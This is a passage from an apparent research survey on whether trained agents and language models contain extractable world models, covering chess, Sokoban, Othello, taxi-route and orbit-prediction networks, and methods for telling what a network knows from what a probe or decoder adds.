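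Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as "part of a learned transition model", which is fair because the weights encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it in a given direction. The weights are the same for every square, so unlike the decoded plans, they cover pushes that the agent will never choose. They also work on boards larger than the 10×10 ones used in training. When the researchers made the weights 1.4 times stronger, the agent solved a 40×40 puzzle.

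This is far from a complete predictor. The rule is only that a box moves one square unless something blocks it, and the network's design makes this easy to learn because every square exchanges information with its neighbours in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues found the rule by inspecting the weights. They did not build a decoder that predicts the next position from any position and push, so there is no measure of how often its predictions would be right.

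Studying the weights also helped settle whether the agent compares plans. In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. The later study found that paths leading in different directions from the same square suppress each other until only the strongest remains. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. The agent therefore chooses between alternatives, although path strength is only a rough substitute for a value. For example, strength doesn't fall with path length, even though the training reward penalized every step.

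### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches, so it might have learned either to look ahead on its own or to recognize good moves by their appearance.

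Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead should matter. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the approximately 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Each has a best line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move.

Their main method was activation patching, which needs no probe. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this makes the correct move much less likely, the original activations on that square contained information Leela needed to choose it.

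The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, which would be expected to matter.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections. Cutting only the one between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

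A probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. These figures are for hard puzzles that Leela solves, and the network may well rely on simpler cues in ordinary positions.

### Does the network predict the opponent?

For a chess player, the environment includes the opponent, so a predictor has to supply the opponent's reply and the resulting position. The evidence that the network represents these is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect when they patched the landing square of the reply. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

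The researchers did find signs that the network works out what a future move would achieve. Some attention heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between, such as squares a knight's move apart. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. In 60% of puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece in this way lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

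Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The landing square of the fifth move mattered in most types of puzzle. Probes could read the seventh move better than chance but with low accuracy, and Cruz places the limit of the network's look-ahead around there. Probes could also read the opponent's replies to some extent, but patching again showed no significant direct effect when a reply landed on a square of its own. This information may influence the network's choice indirectly or not at all.

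Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. This is evidence for the reverse claim because it suggests that the network represents some futures it would not choose, which a predictor also has to cover. But both lines begin with good moves, so these experiments don't show whether the network represents what would follow a bad one.

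### Solutions that the network discards

A plan in the activations doesn't always determine what the agent does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read the top-ranked move at every layer of Leela's network by sending that layer's activations to the output as if the remaining layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the top-ranked move at a middle layer was correct, and sometimes forced checkmate, but the final output was a different move.

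The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the puzzles the network failed to solve. A probe decoded the correct third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and patching produced a similar pattern of effects. Even the network's own estimate of who would win favoured the correct move over the chosen one in 97% of cases.

Most of the correct moves began a line in which the player sacrifices material, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, so they edited the activations of a late layer to make the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

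This is partly good news for someone who wants to extract a predictor, because a decoder that read the look-ahead could find better moves than the agent plays. But it would be wrong about what the agent would do. An overseer who used it to check the agent's plans would approve a sacrifice and then see the agent play a quiet move.

### Looking for the effects of actions directly

*SCULPT-VLA* (2026) looks for changes in the world instead of states or plans. It describes a robot controller with separate groups of activations for the layout of a scene and for how it changes. With the controller frozen, the researchers trained a probe to predict how the distances in a camera image would change between one frame and a later one. Its output was strongest around the parts of the scene where something was about to change. The paper presents these results only as pictures, and they don't show whether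 the forecast would differ if the robot chose another action.

Yang (2026), in *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, asks a more precise question. If an activation h represents the current state, is there a fixed rule for each action that turns h into the activation for the next state? For the maze, a rule for "east" would take the activation for "in A" to the one for "in B", and applying it twice should give the effect of going east twice. Yang looked mainly for rules of the form

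A(h) = Wh + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of numbers, both fitted separately for each action.

Yang applied this to Qwen3-4B, a language model, as it read short texts about containers. Each container was empty or held one of four colours, and an action either emptied it or filled it with a colour. Yang fitted the rules on some containers and tested them on others, measuring how far each prediction was from the real activation after the action. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than assuming nothing changed.

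At layer 28 of 36, a probe could read the state, and editing the state changed the model's answers. But the rules had an average error of 0.52 on new containers, so they missed about half of the change. Improved fitting reduced the error only to 0.47, and none of the rules passed the test of predicting two actions in a row. The method recovered such rules almost perfectly from an artificial system that Yang had built to contain them, so it works if the rules exist.

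Yang also trained small networks to predict where sequences of actions lead in two artificial worlds with about 120 states each. These networks had to learn what the actions do, but again no simple rule carried over to new states.

A network can therefore represent a state and use it without having a simple, reusable rule for each action that an observer could extract. It may still have a transition function, but one that computes the next state in a more complicated way or over several layers. Qwen3-4B also wasn't trained to act in a world of containers. An agent that has to compare actions might develop more regular rules, as the Sokoban agent did for pushing boxes.

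## Agents that act well without an accurate model of outcomes

The Sokoban agent learned part of the rule for what a push does, although its developers rewarded it only for solving puzzles. Training by reward doesn't require an agent to learn such rules. It strengthens whatever behavior worked, so an agent can become very good without recording what its actions lead to.

### One step of learning from reward

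Suppose a delivery robot keeps arriving at the same closed door. It can push the door (A) or ring the bell (B), and it earns one point if it gets through within a minute. Its policy consists of two numbers, h_A and h_B, and the chance that it pushes is

π(A) = e^(h_A) / (e^(h_A) + e^(h_B))

Both numbers start at 0, so at first the robot pushes half the time.

Policy-gradient methods, a standard way of training agents by reward, adjust the numbers after every attempt:

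h ← h + α × reward × ∇ log π(action taken)

Here α is a small step size, and the last term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the robot pushes, h_A rises by α × reward × (1 − π(A)) and h_B falls by the same amount. With α = 0.4, a successful push changes h_A to 0.2 and h_B to −0.2, which raises the chance of pushing from 50% to about 60%. A failed push has a reward of 0, so h_A and h_B stay the same.

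The formula contains the action, its probability and the reward, but not how the door opened. The door may have been unlocked, or somebody inside may have heard the thump and opened it. In both cases the robot earns one point and its numbers change by the same amount.

If pushing works with probability p_A and ringing with probability p_B, the gap between h_A and h_B grows by an average of 2α π(A) π(B) (p_A − p_B) per attempt. Success rates of 0.9 and 0.6 therefore have the same average effect as 0.4 and 0.1. Even the difference between the rates is hard to recover, because the robot's preference also depends on how long it has trained. With α = 0.1, it pushes about 98% of the time after 1,000 attempts if the difference is 0.3, and after 2,000 attempts if the difference is 0.15.

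An observer who reads the finished policy learns that A scored better than B here, which is the one bit that the count by Harwood and colleagues allows for one state and two actions. The observer can't tell:

- how often either action works;
- what happens when a push fails, such as damage to the door;
- whether the door opens by itself or somebody opens it;
- what the robot's push would do if somebody locked the door.

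This example has one door and two numbers, whereas a large network handles millions of situations with the same weights. An update after one attempt therefore also changes what the network does in other situations. If working out the effect of a push earns more reward across many doors than learning a separate habit for each, the updates will strengthen that computation, even though the formula has no term for prediction. Something like this presumably happened in Sokoban. Since trial and error can produce an agent with or without a predictor, researchers have to examine particular networks to find out what they learned.

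### Othello from local rules

Probes can recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but they don't show how the network computes it. A person following a game would update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to compute the effects of many moves at once.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from a 2024 project by jylin04 and colleagues, traces one rule the network uses. When a player plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule shifts the network's internal board toward B4, C4 and D4 all belonging to that player. This is often right, because a disc placed at the edge tends to trap the discs beside it, but it is wrong if the move trapped discs only along another line. Later layers then correct the board.

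The case study suggests that the network computes the whole board by adding up many rules like this. In the same project, the researchers found individual neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a move legal. Neurons in three of the layers matched about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

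*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, offers mild evidence against the view that OthelloGPT uses a collection of rough shortcuts. The rules it works with all describe a certain number of one player's discs in a given direction, followed by one of the other player's. Each is a case of Othello's actual rule for flipping discs. A network with a correct rule for every case would have the game's full transition function, stored as separate rules.

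The heuristics also seem to contribute to a single representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a linear probe that classified each tile with 99.4% accuracy, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained it again. Its accuracy fell to 33%, the same as guessing among three options. That layer therefore contains no second copy of the board that a linear probe could find.

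These rules compute what is on the board, not which move to play. An observer can learn more from them than from the robot's preference for pushing.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A navigation network is closer to an agent because it receives a destination and chooses turns to reach it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built routes between the pickup and dropoff points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". The training data included no map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

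One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. On new pairs of origin and destination, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues argue that choosing legal next steps is weak evidence of having a map. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

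They therefore tested whether the networks treat two routes to the same place alike. Two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination share the same legal continuations. They also forced the networks to take detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones.

| Trained on | Same place, same continuations (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
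|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The result included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes as often as the network made them, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

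### A faithful map and a network that loses its place

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute that conclusion for the random-walk network. They found a distinct direction in its activations for nearly every intersection, and could read the taxi's position from these directions. The network also uses them. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection next to the destination, the network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used a random intersection instead.

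They then tested for streets, which are the environment's transition function. They inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the correct next intersection. A separate linear probe for each move identified the next intersection with 89.2% accuracy on intersections not used to fit it. This is close to the fixed rule for each action that Yang looked for in Qwen3-4B and did not find.

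According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but makes illegal turns because it represents its current position incorrectly. It encodes thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their directions overlap. On unusually long rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from many such rides, with a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, compared with about 9 in training.

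If this diagnosis is right, reinforcing the correct position should help. Doing so raised the share of rides with only legal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. The remaining failures suggest that either the network has other problems or this repair was too crude.

The two networks trained on shortest routes are a different matter.

| Trained on | Intersections that are easy to decode | Next intersection decoded correctly | Error when steering toward a compass direction |
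|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Varied shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° |

All three networks have what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination that influences which turn they choose. The first two seem to represent little of the map, although a decoder can miss information that a network stores in another form. Vafa and colleagues had used another type of probe to decode the taxi's current intersection from the shortest-route network with 91% accuracy, averaged over rides, so busy intersections counted for more. But that probe recovered only the taxi's position. Together, the poor results for streets and the collapse after a few detours are good evidence that this network finds shortest routes without an accurate model of where other turns lead.

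The likely reason is its training data. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn, so they contain no information about how to recover from one. The random-walk network also had more examples, but quantity can't be the whole explanation, since the network trained on 31 million varied shortest routes did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that do well on goals with many steps and after any sequence of earlier events. The shortest-route network falls far short of that standard because it can't cope with a handful of random turns. It therefore isn't a counterexample to the theorem, even though it accepts thousands of destinations and nearly always succeeds.

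### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A system that predicts extremely well may not represent the mechanism behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

They then trained it further on a small number of correct gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. It predicted them poorly, although a network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to summarize the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. The program found a different law for each sample. All five were nonsensical, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance. The program recovered the correct law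 from the predictions of a comparison model that had received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities.

This method measures what a network learns easily, not what its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues applied it to Othello and found that networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal. Some networks they trained to output the whole board got discs wrong but still produced boards with exactly the right legal moves. A network can apparently recover only as much of the state as its task requires.

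In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure with orbits to the format of the data. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use and measured how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity (again, a score of 1 is perfect).

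| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given 100 past positions, the network fits an ellipse to them and continues the curve, but when given only two, it computes the force. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force, so a network given only two positions can hardly predict the third accurately without calculating something close to the force.

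Liu and colleagues found that the ellipse-fitting network made the better long-range predictions. It predicts very well as long as nothing disturbs the planet. But if the object were a spacecraft that fired its engine halfway through an orbit, the ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would then be wrong, while the force rule would still work from the new position and speed. Predicting the effect of an action therefore requires the force rule, and a network can be accurate on undisturbed orbits without having learned it.

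### Arithmetic with a collection of heuristics

Language models can also give correct answers without following a general procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped activations between prompts to identify the neurons that affected the answers, and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers.

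Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One activates for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. No single rule produces the answer, but several together can narrow it down. For example, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, for answers between 140 and 165, leaves only 158.

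Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules that people can recognize. To check that the rules matter, they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on the arithmetic problems to which that rule applied. It fell less on other problems. Even with all their neurons on, the language models got some problems wrong, mainly because the rules together gave too little support to the correct answer, which would not happen with a proper algorithm for subtraction.

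The result may not hold for all language models. These four treat a number such as 226 as one symbol, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which process single digits might work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports that caution. In its experiments, models trained from scratch to add numbers spread over several symbols developed circular representations, in which numbers repeat in a cycle like the hours on a clock. With one symbol per number, several strategies worked, and chance differences in training determined which representations appeared. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) offers a rival account of ordinary language models, based on circular representations. Nikankin and colleagues consider such circular features real but only part of a larger collection.

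### Chess without search

One chess network forecasts who will win but not what will happen next, which puts it between the robot with its two numbers and a full predictor. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion examples and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a transformer to reproduce the estimates without searching.

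The transformer takes a chess position and a move, and returns probabilities for 128 ranges of the chance of winning. To choose a move, a short loop runs the transformer on every legal move and plays the one with the best forecast. On Lichess, this player reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. Because of that gap, *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) calls such networks "master" strength instead. The transformer also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data.

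The transformer forecasts the result of a move, which is part of what a predictor does, but its output doesn't include the opponent's reply or any of the positions on the way to that result. An observer can't work out the next position from the forecast either, because an enormous number of positions share each of the 128 ranges.

This omission affects how it plays. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so a smaller version of the transformer once chose a mate in five moves over a mate in three. The transformer keeps no record of its plans and may switch between winning lines until it makes a mistake or draws. The researchers therefore consulted Stockfish whenever the top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. A system that predicted positions could have worked out which moves brought checkmate closer.

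An observer who knows the rules of chess can also use the network to predict a whole game between strong players. The observer makes a move on a board, gives the network the new position, plays the reply it rates best for the opponent, and repeats the process. The network supplies only the players' choices, while the transition function for the pieces comes from the rules. In an environment with unknown rules, the observer could not work out the new state to give the network after the first move.

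A network's activations may hold more information than its output. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's network, which also plays well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces further tactical considerations through the same network. But strong play doesn't establish that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer looks ahead. Stockfish used an explicit model of the game to plan and compute scores before training, and the transformer had to learn only those scores.

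### The world as its own model

Some agents need no forecast because they can act and see what happens. This is why Rodney Brooks called the world its own best model. He built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, that connected sensors to motors without a central map. Such a robot doesn't need to predict that a chair will block its way, because it can sense where the chair is now. A stored map could be out of date if somebody had just moved the chair.

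The maze robot could reach the exit this way without an estimate of how often the ice holds, but it would need one to choose in advance between the ice and the dry passage.

Brooks's approach works best when feedback is fast and mistakes do little harm. It works badly in Sokoban, where testing a move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent also sees the outcome of an action only after taking it, but an overseer who wants to check a dangerous plan needs to know the outcome beforehand.

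Many software agents can safely try an action and see what happens. For example, an agent that repairs programs might make a change, run the tests, and undo the change if they fail. It could fix many faults without being able to predict the result of any test. Decoding its network might recover a good strategy for using tests, but not a model of how the program behaves. Likewise, if an agent consults a map or a simulator before every decision, the knowledge about outcomes may be entirely in that tool, in which case the tool is the place to look for a predictor. Ruoss and colleagues' chess player is a small example, since it relied on Stockfish to finish the game in won positions.

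### When heuristics add up to a model

Someone who believes that capable agents must contain predictors could reply that enough heuristics, covering enough situations, amount to a world model. This is correct for rules that predict the next state, because the definition of a world model doesn't specify how a system makes its predictions. For example, a complete list of Othello's 1,036 patterns gives the next board for every legal move, so it is reasonable to call the list a model of Othello even though it consists of many small rules.

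The reply fails for rules about what to do. The delivery robot could learn a separate preference for each of a million doors without storing what happens after a push. More such rules make the robot more capable, but an observer would still have to infer the outcomes from its choices, which is possible only if its goals include suitable bets.

How much a collection of rules can cover also depends on the environment. In a room with 20 switches that each control one lamp, 20 rules predict the effect of every action in each of the roughly one million states. If the effect of each switch depended on the settings of all the others, an agent would need about 21 million entries, one for each action in each state, and ordinary experience would not fill them all in. A collection of heuristics would then be accurate in familiar states and unreliable elsewhere.

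Researchers could test for this by leaving some combinations of state and action out of an agent's training, then comparing the decoded predictions for them with what happens. They should choose combinations for which simple shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as an Othello move at A4 that leaves B4 and C4 unchanged. Beckmann and colleagues' test on new intersections was only a partial version of this, because the intersections were new to the probe but not to the network.

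A further test would be to close one street in Manhattan and train a navigation agent on a few rides that meet the closure from the south. Researchers would then ask for routes that would normally reach that street from the north or east. An agent that plans with a single map should avoid the street on all of these routes, while one that relies on separate habits for separate routes will change only its routes from the south. Vafa and colleagues did not test this, because their detours moved the taxi but left the streets unchanged.

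An agent might predict every withheld combination correctly and still fail when a street closes. Its rules would then be an accurate model of Manhattan as it was during training. To predict traffic around the closure, somebody would have to find and correct every rule that involves that street.

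## Separating what the network knows from what the decoder adds

Suppose a network reads a chess position, stores it unchanged in its activations, and then plays a legal move at random. A researcher attaches a decoder that contains the engine Stockfish. The decoder uses the activations to correctly predict the position after any move and how the game would continue between strong players. The network contributed only a copy of its input to these predictions, even though the researcher seems to have extracted an excellent predictor from it.

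Simple decoders can have the same problem. If a researcher trains a linear probe to read the success rate of the ice from the maze robot's activations, and the rate is 0.8 in every example, the probe can learn to output 0.8 regardless of the activations.

To separate what the network knows from what the decoder adds, we need to ask how much of the computation the network has done before the decoder takes over, not only whether its activations contain the relevant information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) relies on the data-processing inequality, under which processing can lose information but never add any. By this measure, no chess network could reveal more about a position than the position itself. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) respond with the example of an encrypted document, which carries as much information about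 its topic as the decrypted version, although a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one.

A milder version of the chess case occurs in practice with verbalizers, language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) invented 200 people with made-up nationalities, favourite foods and other traits. They trained a verbalizer on these facts and applied it to a model that had never seen them, so a faithful decoder should have scored zero. One type of verbalizer averaged 27% over six kinds of question, compared with 24% when the other model had also learned the facts. Guessing explains part of both figures, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer's accuracy did not depend on what the other model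 had learned.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label.

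They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

For a linear probe, this is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. The table compares the linear probe with probes that have a hidden layer and can therefore learn more complicated rules.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
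| Hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units has the highest accuracy on the real labels, but it can also memorize an arbitrary label for most words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity only compares probes, so a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that ELMo supplied 26 of the 97.2 points of accuracy.

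The random labels have to preserve the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing how early a state was. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had learned more than position.

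Selectivity also depends on the activations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from a pretrained language model scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it added less information of its own than rival probes. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain anything useful for a random task. If the activations make words easy to tell apart, any probe can memorize the labels more easily.

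*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. The Stockfish decoder is a counterexample. Suppose the control task labels each position with a random legal move. Stockfish can't memorize these labels because nothing in it changes during training, so with 30 legal moves it would be right about 3% of the time. If it matches the real labels perfectly, its selectivity is 97 points, far higher than that of any probe in the table. Control tasks detect decoders that memorize their training examples, but not decoders that already contain the answer.

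### Untrained networks, small decoders and description length

Running the same probe on an untrained network, as researchers did for Othello-GPT, can rule out that the probe succeeds just because the activations preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang replaced the layers of ELMo that process context with untrained ones, and a linear probe still labelled 96.3% of words correctly. It labelled 96.6% correctly from the second layer of the real ELMo, so training seemed to help very little. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe relied less on memorized words with the trained layer.

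A network trained on a similar task is a more demanding baseline. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a network on Othello games in which the players favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 93% on a network that had never seen such games, because discs pile up in the favoured corner and both networks track the discs. Training on the biased games therefore accounts for only about six percentage points. When Baldwin edited the activations to change the favoured corner, the network's top-ranked move changed, but its old preference never fully disappeared.

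The Stockfish decoder would do equally well on an untrained network that left the position readable. But if the untrained network scrambled the position, the decoder would fail on it and succeed on the network that copies its input. Anyone comparing the two networks would then wrongly attribute the predictions to the copying network.

Researchers can also limit the size of the decoder. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the change barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. A linear probe is too small to contain a chess engine, but a decoder's size is a poor measure of the knowledge it contains. The law of gravity fits on one line, so a very small decoder could contain it and predict orbits from any network that stores the positions and masses.

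*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort of decoding as well as its accuracy, by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. For example, 10,000 yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits without a decoder. If a decoder takes 500 bits to describe and correcting its mistakes takes another 1,000, the total is 1,500, so the labels must be related to the activations by a simple pattern. A decoder that makes no mistakes but takes 9,000 bits to describe has mostly memorized the labels. This method penalizes the use of Stockfish as a decoder only if the researcher includes Stockfish's code in the decoder's description, which is easy to overlook because a probe normally has no built-in knowledge.

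### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Editing the activations tests whether the network uses what the decoder reads. Stockfish fails this test as a decoder. If a researcher edits the stored position so that the network could give checkmate, Stockfish will find the checkmate, but the network will keep playing at random. However, making such an edit requires knowing how the network encodes a position, and a flexible enough guess about the encoding can pass the test by itself.

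Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common form of the test. The researcher proposes an algorithm, for instance for completing the sentence "Ann and Ben met at the park. Ben gave a book to". The algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and then outputs the other name. To see whether a language model follows it, the researcher takes these steps:

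1. Run the model on this sentence and on another one in which the first person is the giver.
2. Use an invertible map, φ, to translate the activations from each run into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to encode who the giver is.
3. Copy those numbers from the second run into the first, translate the result back into activations, and let the model continue.
4. Check whether the model now answers "Ben", as the algorithm would.

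Nobody knows the right φ in advance, so researchers train it to make the model agree with the algorithm as often as possible, and then test it on new examples.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect φ exists for every algorithm that solves the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are;
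- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because each input produces unique activations, φ can use them to identify the input, look up what the algorithm would compute for it, and store the result. After the swap, the inverse of φ can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, φ contains the algorithm, just as the chess decoder contained Stockfish.

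In the maze, for example, the robot that goes east unless a wall blocks it makes the same moves as the robot that plans. If the first robot's network meets the other conditions, some φ will show that it plans too.

The experiments went further than the theorem because some of the networks couldn't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of four sizes on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben, and only the two larger models had learned to complete them. When φ was a neural network, it achieved perfect agreement with the algorithm even for untrained models of all four sizes. Untrained models produce gibberish, so φ itself must have learned the task.

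### Replies to the result

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that a perfect φ exists, not that researchers could find it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. When they trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, agreement was low, which suggests that φ had memorized how to handle particular names. Their ordinary test sentences were also new but used familiar names, so testing on new sentences is not enough if they resemble the training sentences too closely.

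Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough mapping, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the mapping is bizarre, because the mapping would still let someone control the network. But such an implementation may explain very little, they add, because a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new circumstances, and a mapping foreign to the way the system works is unlikely to do that.

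This reply fits the purpose of extracting a predictor, because an observer who needs to know what happens after an untried action can't use a mapping that works only on actions already in the table.

Another reply is to restrict φ to linear maps, which in these experiments could only rotate or reflect the activations. There are several arguments for this:

- Each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily read information that is stored linearly.
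- In the experiment with names, the linear map came close to perfect agreement only for the fully trained model, whereas the flexible one did so from the start.
- Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

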